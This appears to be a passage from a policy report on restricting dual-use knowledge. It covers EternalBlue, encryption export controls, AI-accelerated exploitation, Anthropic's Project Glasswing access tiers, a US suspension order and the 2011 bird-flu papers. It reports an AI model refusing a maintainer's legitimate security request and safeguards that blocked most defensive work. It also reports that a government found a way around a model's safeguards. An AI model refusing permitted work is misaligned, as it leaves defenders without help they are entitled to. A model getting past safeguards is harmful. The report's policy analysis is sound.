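Both studies also predate AI systems that can search code by themselves. Silvanovich says Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and warns that different parties are more likely to find the same flaw. If so, even the higher estimate from 2017 may now be too low.

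### The vulnerability behind EternalBlue

Rediscovery is only one way for a secret to get out. The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a vulnerability in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers, and wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue. According to a *Washington Post* investigation from May 2017, the agency used the exploit for more than five years. Officials discussed whether it was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft about the vulnerability, but they kept it secret because the exploit was an extremely productive source of intelligence.

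The agency warned Microsoft only after it learned that somebody had obtained its tools. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On 12 May attackers used it in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June other attackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which caused billions of dollars in damage.

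The secrecy left Microsoft and its customers unaware of the vulnerability for years, and attackers eventually obtained it anyway. The secrecy also made the leak worse. Reporting a vulnerability lets the vendor repair it, but the NSA had turned this one into a reliable weapon, which much less skilled people could use once it was stolen. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft to the American military losing some of its Tomahawk missiles, and called on governments to report vulnerabilities instead of stockpiling them.

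Defenders share some of the blame, since the patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry began. Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected health service organisations were all running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. If the NSA had reported the flaw earlier, the patch would still have revealed its location to attackers, as every patch does. But attackers would have had to write their own exploit, and hospitals would have had years to install the patch instead of two months.

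The agency may have had exclusive knowledge for less time than it thought. In 2019 Symantec reported that a hacking group widely linked to China had used variants of some of the leaked tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an attack. If so, each use of a secret exploit risks revealing it to the victim, and estimates of rediscovery leave out this risk.

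The intelligence from EternalBlue may have prevented serious harm, and outsiders can't check whether it did, so the case doesn't prove that a government should report every vulnerability at once. It is much stronger evidence against keeping a vulnerability secret for years when it affects hundreds of millions of computers, including those in the agency's own country.

### Export controls that weakened defences

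The American government has also restricted knowledge and tools that people use to protect themselves. In the 1990s it limited the strength of encryption that companies could export, so that its intelligence agencies could still read foreign communications. Software companies responded by building strong encryption into their products for Americans and weak encryption for everybody else.

The government lifted most of these limits by 2000, but the weak option remained in much software, partly because removing it might have broken connections to old systems. In March 2015 researchers revealed an attack called FREAK. Someone who could intercept a connection between a browser and a website could make both use the weak encryption, even if both supported the strong kind. Breaking the weak encryption took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of encrypted websites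 were vulnerable, including the NSA's public site.

Two months later another team described a similar attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015). Many websites shared the same numbers in their weak encryption, so after a week of preparation the team could break individual connections in about a minute. They could have compromised connections to about 7 per cent of the million most popular encrypted sites.

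The limits therefore left Americans exposed as well as foreigners, and the exposure lasted for about fifteen years after the government stopped defending the policy. The limits also failed to stop strong encryption from spreading. This failure is somewhat different from EternalBlue, because encryption is mainly a defensive technology. But it shows that a control can change how people build software, and those changes may outlast the control.

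Governments made a more targeted attempt in 2013, when members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on intrusion software to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. But the controls also covered technology for developing intrusion software, which could include the exploit a researcher writes to prove that a vulnerability is real. An American who sent such an exploit to a vendor in Germany might have needed an export licence, and so might a company that shared one with its own staff abroad.

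In May 2015 the US Department of Commerce proposed rules to put the controls into effect and received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. That year, the legal complications led HP to withdraw its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers would have revealed vulnerabilities to vendors. Waiting weeks for a licence is a serious obstacle when a vendor has only 90 days to write a patch.

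In December 2017, after the backlash that Happe and colleagues describe, the members agreed to exempt technical information that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States brought its version into effect in 2022, with an exception that lets companies make most defensive exports without a licence. The revised controls depend much more on who receives a tool and what they will do with it, which makes sense because a researcher's exploit and a spy's can be the same code.

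### AI shortens the defender's window

Monthly disclosures of software vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by two-thirds, from about 11 to about 18.

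More than 67,000 vulnerabilities had received an official identifier in 2026 by late September, and analysts had seen attackers use only about one in every 500. Some exploitation goes unnoticed, and attackers will use some of the newest vulnerabilities later. But defenders who can tell which few vulnerabilities matter don't need to install every patch at the same speed.

Google's analysts attribute the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly using high-risk vulnerabilities, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to use AI to analyse patches, announcements and published exploits than to use it to find unknown vulnerabilities. If so, much of the recent harm comes from attackers making faster use of public information. That would justify delaying publication only if the patch were delayed too, because attackers can get most of what they need from the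 patch alone.

In a case from February, an AI research agent found a serious vulnerability in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human guidance. Within four days of the public disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using the vulnerability, and five more were using it by the seventh day. The AI gave defenders a warning they might not otherwise have had, but an organisation that installed patches once a month could easily have installed this one too late.

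Silvanovich now thinks it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attackers have an exploit as soon as a patch appears. This is why Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days it allowed for installing patches. When attackers needed weeks to work out a vulnerability from its patch, keeping the details private gave users time to update. If attackers need only minutes, keeping them private may do more harm than good, because users think they are safe.

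Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, reports that attackers first tried to exploit a vulnerability in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after its disclosure, although nobody had published an exploit. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, they took 20 hours. These cases are better evidence of how fast attackers learn from a new patch than a widely repeated estimate that the paper also cites. That estimate puts the average time from a patch to the first exploitation at minus seven days, compared with about 63 days in 2018 and 2019. A negative time means that the attack began before the patch existed, and a few zero-days that attackers used for months can pull the average down a long way.

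AI has also begun to carry out whole attacks. Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer, in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model performed entirely. An AI attacker can go straight from reading about a vulnerability to using it.

### When a rumour is enough

Madhavapeddy maintains open-source software in the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 he received a private report of a vulnerability in cohttp, a library for building web servers. Before studying the report in detail, he asked an AI model to look for similar problems in the affected code. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused because of its security restrictions, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related problems. His agent then wrote a working exploit in under a minute.

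He later posted a proposed fix publicly for other programmers to check. About ten minutes afterwards, somebody began probing his website for the same kind of vulnerability. He concluded that automated systems were watching public code for fixes, and that an AI agent can now find a bug from just a rumour of it. In a shorter post, Madhavapeddy (2026) wrote that the fix matters less than the knowledge that the bug exists.

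This is one maintainer's experience, and the timing of the probes could be a coincidence, because automated scanners constantly check websites for common kinds of vulnerability. Madhavapeddy also knew which code to examine and roughly what was wrong with it, which is more than many rumours would reveal. But his test with the AI agent doesn't depend on the probes, and anyone with a similar hint could have done the same before the fix was public.

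An older experiment that he cites also suggests that hints are valuable. Fang and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-4 a set of 15 known vulnerabilities. It exploited 13 of them (87 per cent) when it had the official public descriptions, but only one (7 per cent) without them. A public description is much more detailed than a rumour, but newer models can probably work from less. They can also find more flaws without a hint, so hints may eventually matter less.

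The finding is a particular problem for embargoes, the periods in which a small group prepares a fix before everyone else is told about the flaw. For an important open-source library, the group may include the finder, several maintainers and the companies that distribute it. Any of them might mention the problem in a chat channel or post an odd-looking change to the code. Embargoes used to survive such small leaks because outsiders still needed skilled work to find the vulnerability. Now the group has to hide that a problem exists, as well as the details.

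In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who takes Madhavapeddy's account to show that the speed of discovery seems incompatible with existing embargo practices in open source. That may be too strong for short embargoes in small groups, because an attacker who has heard nothing still has to choose among millions of programs. Silvanovich also believes that delaying disclosure still has some short-term benefit. The argument for a long embargo, or one that includes dozens of organisations, is much weaker.

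Project Zero deliberately takes a small risk of this kind. Willis (2025) announced that the team would reveal within about a week that it had reported a vulnerability, and it still publishes the vendor, the product and the date. This is meant to help companies that build on other companies' products, such as phone makers that use another firm's chips, because a chip maker's patch doesn't protect phones until the phone makers ship it. The announcement leaves out the kind of vulnerability, and everyone can already assume that a complicated product contains one, so it should help an attacker much less than the hint helped Madhavapeddy.

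Open-source maintainers have fewer ways to respond than large companies. Google can send a fix directly to people who use Chrome, but Madhavapeddy has no control over the computers that run his library. A reader's comment under Schneier's post lists his proposals, which include preparing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously and having network companies block attacks before users install the patch. If fixes are prepared in private, fewer people can check whether they work. He also wants access to the most capable models, which some defenders already have through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

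Even with those models, maintainers would have to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and release it. Madhavapeddy cites research from May 2026 that identifies this work as the new bottleneck. Finding vulnerabilities faster can leave users worse off if it only lengthens the queue of unfixed ones, because somebody might leak or rediscover any of them.

### The case for publishing exploit code

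People who find a flaw must also decide whether to publish a working exploit along with the description. Douglas McKee, director of vulnerability intelligence at the security company Rapid7, argues in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world* that they usually should. Sophisticated attackers will write their own exploits anyway, so withholding the code only keeps defenders from studying what they face. With a public exploit, defenders can test whether their systems are vulnerable and whether an attack would set off their alarms. Security companies can also give the code to an AI model and, within seconds, get rules for detecting the attack.

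McKee accepts that publication can do harm. In December 2025 attackers used a public exploit for React2Shell, a vulnerability in popular software for building websites, to target more than 50 organisations within hours. He also accepts that publication helps unskilled attackers, but thinks a secret exploit in the hands of a capable group is far more dangerous. Rapid7 has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells security products and owns Metasploit, a collection of exploits for testing computer security.

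His argument is convincing for vulnerabilities that capable attackers are already using. Defenders then need to recognise the attack, and withholding the code protects them only from less skilled imitators. The argument is weaker when attacks have not begun and many users have not installed the patch. A detection rule helps only organisations that have the staff and products to use it, while a public exploit threatens everyone who runs the program. Mitra and Ransbotham's finding about busy periods also supports caution in a year when monthly disclosures have doubled.

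AI makes the decision to publish an exploit matter less. An attacker who can use a model to derive an exploit from a patch in minutes gains little from a published one, and a defender with the same model can write one for testing just as quickly. Publication now makes the most difference to people who lack a capable model or whose model refuses to help, as Claude Fable refused Madhavapeddy. These people include both small defenders and casual criminals, so someone who finds a flaw might reasonably release a harmless test for it first and the full exploit only after most users have installed the patch.

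## Giving defenders early access to capable AI models

A company whose AI model can find thousands of software flaws has to decide when to release it, since anyone with access can use it to look for flaws. The company can give defenders a head start by withholding the model from the public while chosen defenders use it to search their own software, write patches and send them to users. It releases the model more widely later, often with safeguards against misuse.

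Early access is similar to coordinated disclosure, except that the embargo covers a tool instead of a single finding. It is harder to plan because the head start ends when attackers get an equivalent model, so nobody can promise defenders 90 days. As Commey's formula implies, the head start helps only to the extent that defenders finish their repairs before it ends.

### From GPT-2 to models that find flaws

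OpenAI tried a staged release with GPT-2 in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest in November. Between releases it looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers, and by November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could mean that the delay worked, that few people wanted to misuse the model, or that nobody noticed those who did. Staged release suits a model that finds software flaws better than one that writes plausible text, because defenders with early access can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers can use it to look for them.

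*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, gives a general reason to expect such a head start. As training becomes cheaper, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. But the developers with the most computing power can also train better models than before, so they tend to stay ahead. Suppose a model able to break into well-protected systems costs $1 billion to train this year and $100 million in three years. A few leading companies would have it first, and they and governments could prepare before others catch up.

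The case for early access depends on leading developers reaching a capability before others do, but how long the others will take to catch up is a separate question. The lead shrinks if somebody steals the model, or if a cheaper model with better software around it can do the same work. To use their lead, the developers also have to notice what their model can do and act on it.

### Project Glasswing

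On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

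The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Maintainers had patched both. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash.

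The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 91 per cent as real but only 62 per cent as high or critical.

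Anthropic then widened access in several steps. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The partners could at first share little of what they found, but the technology news site Techzine reported that Anthropic later let them pass findings to regulators and open-source maintainers.

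Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. By 12 June it had nevertheless released Claude Fable 5 to the public, a model of the same class whose safeguards blocked most cybersecurity work. So the safeguards were strong but imprecise, and many users complained that they blocked too much.

In August Anthropic began restricting what people could get out of Claude Mythos 5, as well as who could use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers could have the model scan their code and would receive a list of flaws and suggested patches. They could not give it other instructions. This is a sensible way to reach more defenders, but a list of flaws can still help attackers because, as Madhavapeddy found,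 another model can sometimes turn a hint into an exploit. The arrangement therefore depends on customers scanning only code they own, and much of the code companies use is open source and also runs on other people's computers.

Since October, vetted security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the change, and existing Glasswing members moved to the least restricted tier. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of the safeguards on 50 tasks with another model, Claude Opus 5.5:

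| Access | What it is for | Result on 50 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Public | General use | All blocked |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | 46 blocked |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus authorised attacks on a client's systems | None blocked, 34 completed |
| Specialized Access | Work by a few verified organisations authorised to test safety systems | Not reported |

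The model also completed 34 tasks with no safeguards, so the safeguards in the Red Team tier did not measurably limit it on this test. Protection against misuse in that tier came from the vetting and any later monitoring.

### What the figures count

Anthropic's figures for flaws found and fixed seem to conflict with each other and with those of its critics. The most prominent critic is the security company VulnCheck, whose researcher Patrick Garrity has tracked the project since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 37,966 findings by November, of which only 217 were marked fixed. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws. Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public dashboard of its work on open-source software, with a ledger of individual findings. Most of the conflict disappears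 once it is clear what each figure covers:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 129,000 | Verified flaws from April to July, according to a survey of some Glasswing partners | The Hacker News |
| 5,500 | Further verified flaws from open-source scans, April to October | The Hacker News |
| 37,966 | Possible flaws that Claude models had found in open-source software by 2 November, most of them unchecked | Anthropic |
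| 7,349 | Entries on the public ledger, for findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report | Anthropic |
| 5,087 | Findings reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | Anthropic |
| 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch | Anthropic |
| 217 | Ledger entries marked fixed | VulnCheck |
| 1,654 | Ledger entries marked as duplicates | VulnCheck |

VulnCheck calls the repair rate of 0.6 per cent (217 of 37,966) a "staggering failure", but maintainers can't be expected to repair flaws that nobody has told them about. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and pointed out that the dashboard counts every patch maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic's report. On that count, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported findings, or 12 per cent. In May, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability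 disclosure dashboard*, recorded 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6 per cent.

VulnCheck also found that the number of ledger entries marked fixed had risen by only 15 since early September. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208, from the 421 that *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had noted. Repairs had continued, and the ledger seems to be a poor record of them, but most of the reported findings had no patch.

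The 129,000 figure is much harder to assess because it covers flaws that partners found largely out of public view. Outsiders cannot check the count or learn how many of the flaws the partners repaired. Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. That estimate would be fair if the others had similar results, but partners with impressive results may have been more likely to answer.

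Anthropic's claim that 94.2 per cent of findings are real covers only the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Another 3,225 went to maintainers without that review, some at the maintainers' request. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner by November. They had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. In September Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

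Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. Anthropic sells access to its models and a code-scanning product, while VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises it at the end of its September analysis. Cornelißen also runs a small AI scanning service. They mostly agree on the raw numbers, so readers can decide which to compare.

### Repair is slower than discovery

Anthropic acknowledged in May that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code did better, as they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report and agree with it. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

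The flood of reports can weaken an embargo. According to Cornelißen, curl's maintainers decided in October to accept reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, because they were receiving an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. They evidently no longer thought secrecy was worth the work for minor flaws. Large companies are struggling too. In a survey of 214 experts, nearly half of large enterprises closed or shelved findings they had not confirmed (Zorz, 2026, *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*). Even when attackers are known to be using a flaw, repair is often incomplete. According to Verizon's data, only 26 per cent of the detected vulnerabilities that CISA lists as known to be exploited were fully remediated (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*).

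On 8 October Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough. Anthropic started a programme that sends engineers to help protect power grids, water systems and transport. It also began offering free scans to open-source projects that request them (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers are less likely to ignore the results of a scan they requested. But most of Anthropic's support for open source consists of credits for using the model, including a $35 million fund announced in August. Credits may help with writing and testing patches, but they don't pay volunteers to take time off work to review them.

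The American government has its own coordination programme, Gold Eagle. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Slow repair also makes the defenders' own records dangerous. Anthropic holds details of tens of thousands of possible flaws, most of them unpatched, in software that much of the internet relies on. It had confirmed some flaws but not yet reported them because it lacked the capacity. These records are close to assembled knowledge, so a thief could benefit from them without the model. Publishing hashes instead of details is a good precaution, but it doesn't protect the files that contain those details.

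### Signs that others are catching up

Other people are finding some of the same flaws. In September Garrity counted 18 findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. By November, 1,654 ledger entries, or 23 per cent of the total, were marked as duplicates. If all were independent discoveries, the rate would be slightly above the 15 to 20 per cent a year that Herr, Schneier and Morris found in 2017, and over a shorter period. But the September ledger listed only two duplicates, so much of the jump probably reflects a belated update. Some entries may also be flaws that Claude found twice. The 18 earlier patches are better evidence of rediscovery, but defenders wrote them, and nobody knows how many flaws attackers have found and kept to themselves.

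VulnCheck doubts that the flaws are useful to attackers. It credits Anthropic with discovering 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities and found attacks using only two of them. But few vulnerabilities are ever exploited, and two cases are too few to show that these are less dangerous than others. The low number would also be a sign of success if the flaws were patched before attackers could use them.

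Other models have similar abilities, though people disagree about how similar. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the idea that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the data. The complaint about data is fair, but on the comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks, and Mozilla's results also suggest a real improvement over older Claude models. Anthropic accepted that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

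Performance also depends on the software around a model, which can divide a large program into parts, run many searches at once and discard doubtful results. A cheaper model with good software may find much of what a better model would, which is a serious objection to restricting one model, particularly as the software is easier to get. Anthropic gives its own version to qualifying security teams, and Cisco has published a specification for building a system like the one it uses. When Claude Fable refused to help Madhavapeddy, he turned to DeepSeek's model, which suggests that a restriction can then mainly hinder cautious people.

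In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By September, five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI is not an attacker, so this did not by itself end the defenders' head start. But it shows that defenders may gain little time under Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument when several companies are close to the lead.

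### Other schemes and the American order

OpenAI has also used trusted access, a form of managed access in which a developer gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* reports that OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised in security, with selected users. In late June, this time at the American government's request, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company thought optimal.

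The government had already imposed a stricter limit on Anthropic on 12 June, when it ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and notes that companies may now need to establish their users' nationalities.

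The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government seemed to have learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a workaround. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that recalling every model that had one narrow failure would stop almost all new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

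The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June a Commerce Department letter cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and on 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to meet its commitments or circumstances change. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it remained unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy the government.

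If Anthropic described the evidence correctly, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in giving this account, though, and without the government's evidence it's hard to be sure there was no greater danger. The order did keep both models from defenders, although those with the older Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it. Nationality was also a crude test, because it excluded security staff at allied companies and would have let in an American criminal.

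A separate executive order that month created a voluntary framework under which developers can offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The government could use that time to test a model, but the wait delays the defenders' work, so it makes sense only if rivals are more than a few weeks behind.

### Defenders who are left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members. HaystackID, which publishes a security newsletter, pointed out that defenders outside the project face the same threats without having the tool.

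Anthropic can reply that organisations without access also benefit. A hospital can install a patch that Microsoft wrote with Mythos's help without using Mythos itself, and Anthropic chose most members because a successful attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with shared software is probably the best use of a small number of places. But it doesn't help with programs a hospital commissioned for itself or systems it configured badly, and organisations that are slow to install patches may be worse off, because attackers can study each patch to find the flaw it fixes.

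The October tiers reduce the problem but don't remove it. Anthropic lets independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug hunters apply for Defense Access, but individuals cannot apply for the other two tiers. Small organisations also have to know the programme exists, complete the application and find someone to deal with the results. Admitting more people makes leaks and misuse more likely, so no level of access suits everyone.

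Other countries also worry that they could suddenly lose access. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and called for the European Union to secure its own AI. A country that expects to lose access has a reason to build its own models or adopt open-weight ones, which nobody can switch off. Restrictions meant to limit who has an ability could therefore speed up its spread.

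A delay can still help against casual attackers, who matter a lot in Commey's calculations. They are unlikely to build good software around a weaker model, and the public version of Opus 5.5 blocked every task in the test. But they could rent time on an open-weight model, so the delay protects against them only while open-weight models remain much less capable.

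## Biology: withheld papers, restricted pathogens and funding bans

Biological attacks are rare, so the evidence about controlling biological knowledge comes mostly from a few disputes over publication and from studies of the burdens the rules impose. Accidents matter more in biology than in software, since a well-meaning laboratory may repeat a published experiment and let the organism escape. Withholding a paper makes such repeats less likely, but the first laboratory still has the organism and could release it by accident.

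### Three papers that appeared in full

Scientists who make alarming discoveries about pathogens have generally published them. Three such publications come up in many arguments about dual-use biology.

| Publication | What it revealed | The fear | What defenders gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | An Australian team working on pest control had made a virus that killed even vaccinated mice | Somebody might alter smallpox in a similar way | A warning that a vaccine could fail, and a reason to study other treatments |
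| 1918 influenza, 2005 | American researchers had completed the genome of the 1918 virus and recreated it | The original virus killed tens of millions of people | Clues to why it was so severe, and later evidence from mice that some modern vaccines protect against it |
| Horsepox, 2018 | A Canadian team had recreated a relative of smallpox without a natural sample | Others might do the same with smallpox | A candidate for a new smallpox vaccine, though safer vaccines than the traditional one already existed |

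Before the 1918 work appeared, the American government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a new panel of outside experts, which unanimously supported publication. Two journals rejected the horsepox team's paper before a third accepted it. But journalists had reported the result six months before the paper came out, so even if every journal had refused it, readers would have known that the experiment worked, though not the method.

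No one is known to have misused these papers, but that is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose each paper carried a 1 per cent chance of misuse a year, the figure Esvelt assumed for a virus capable of causing a pandemic. By 2026 the papers had been public for a combined total of about 54 years. The chance of no misuse in that time would be 0.99^54, or 58 per cent, so a clean record is quite likely even if the risk is unacceptable.

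### The bird flu papers of 2011

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that sometimes infects people but has not spread easily between them. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* cites 577 confirmed human cases by January 2012, of which 340 (59 per cent) were fatal. Some scientists thought the true death rate was far lower, because the count left out people with few or no symptoms. Others defended estimates between 30 and 80 per cent.

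In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The American government had funded both teams. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

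The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and American officials asked the advisory board what to do. The board had no legal power over the papers. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was also no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project once its authors had submitted them to a journal.

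In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish only if they removed the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board was mainly worried about deliberate misuse and thought this risk outweighed benefits such as helping people develop vaccines or watch bird populations for dangerous mutations. Under the plan described in *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, authorised researchers would still have received the full details.

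But nobody had a system for giving them those details. In February 2012, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. The American government then asked the board to consider revised versions of the papers. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), redaction was no longer an option, so members had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In March they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's (Epstein, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025).

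*One Study, Two Paths* gives two reasons for the reversal. First, the board had come to think the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. For example, Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. Second, according to board member Ken Berns, officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international way to send the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job.

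The practical problem matters more for later cases, because redaction without a way to share the missing details keeps them from defenders as well as attackers. In 2012 many of the defenders were in countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Egypt, where H5N1 was infecting people. Exclusion could also make such countries less willing to cooperate. Indonesia had already stopped sharing virus samples for a time in 2007 because it feared it could not afford the vaccines foreign companies made from them.

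The Dutch government tried to control the paper through export law, telling Fouchier that European rules on dual-use technology required a licence to send his manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement, arguing that the rules exempt basic scientific research. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the exemption did not apply. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence. The requirement did not keep any of the paper from being published, but it gave the Dutch government a possible veto over a paper that scientists in many countries wanted to read.

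*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Redaction would probably have done little to stop highly skilled attackers. They already knew from Fouchier's announcement that the experiment was possible, and two teams had succeeded at about the same time. A Chinese team published related results in 2013. But all three teams worked in leading flu laboratories, and redaction was more likely to stop the less experienced people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Nobody knows how many of them would want to make such a virus.

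Health agencies can now check samples from birds and other animals for the changes the two teams found. This helps, but it is hard to tell how much, since a virus might become transmissible through different changes. The months of delay seem to have helped less. Unlike a software vendor working on a patch, defenders had no fix to finish before publication, and the officials who might have set up a way to share the details did not.

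### A funding pause and a review that rarely happened

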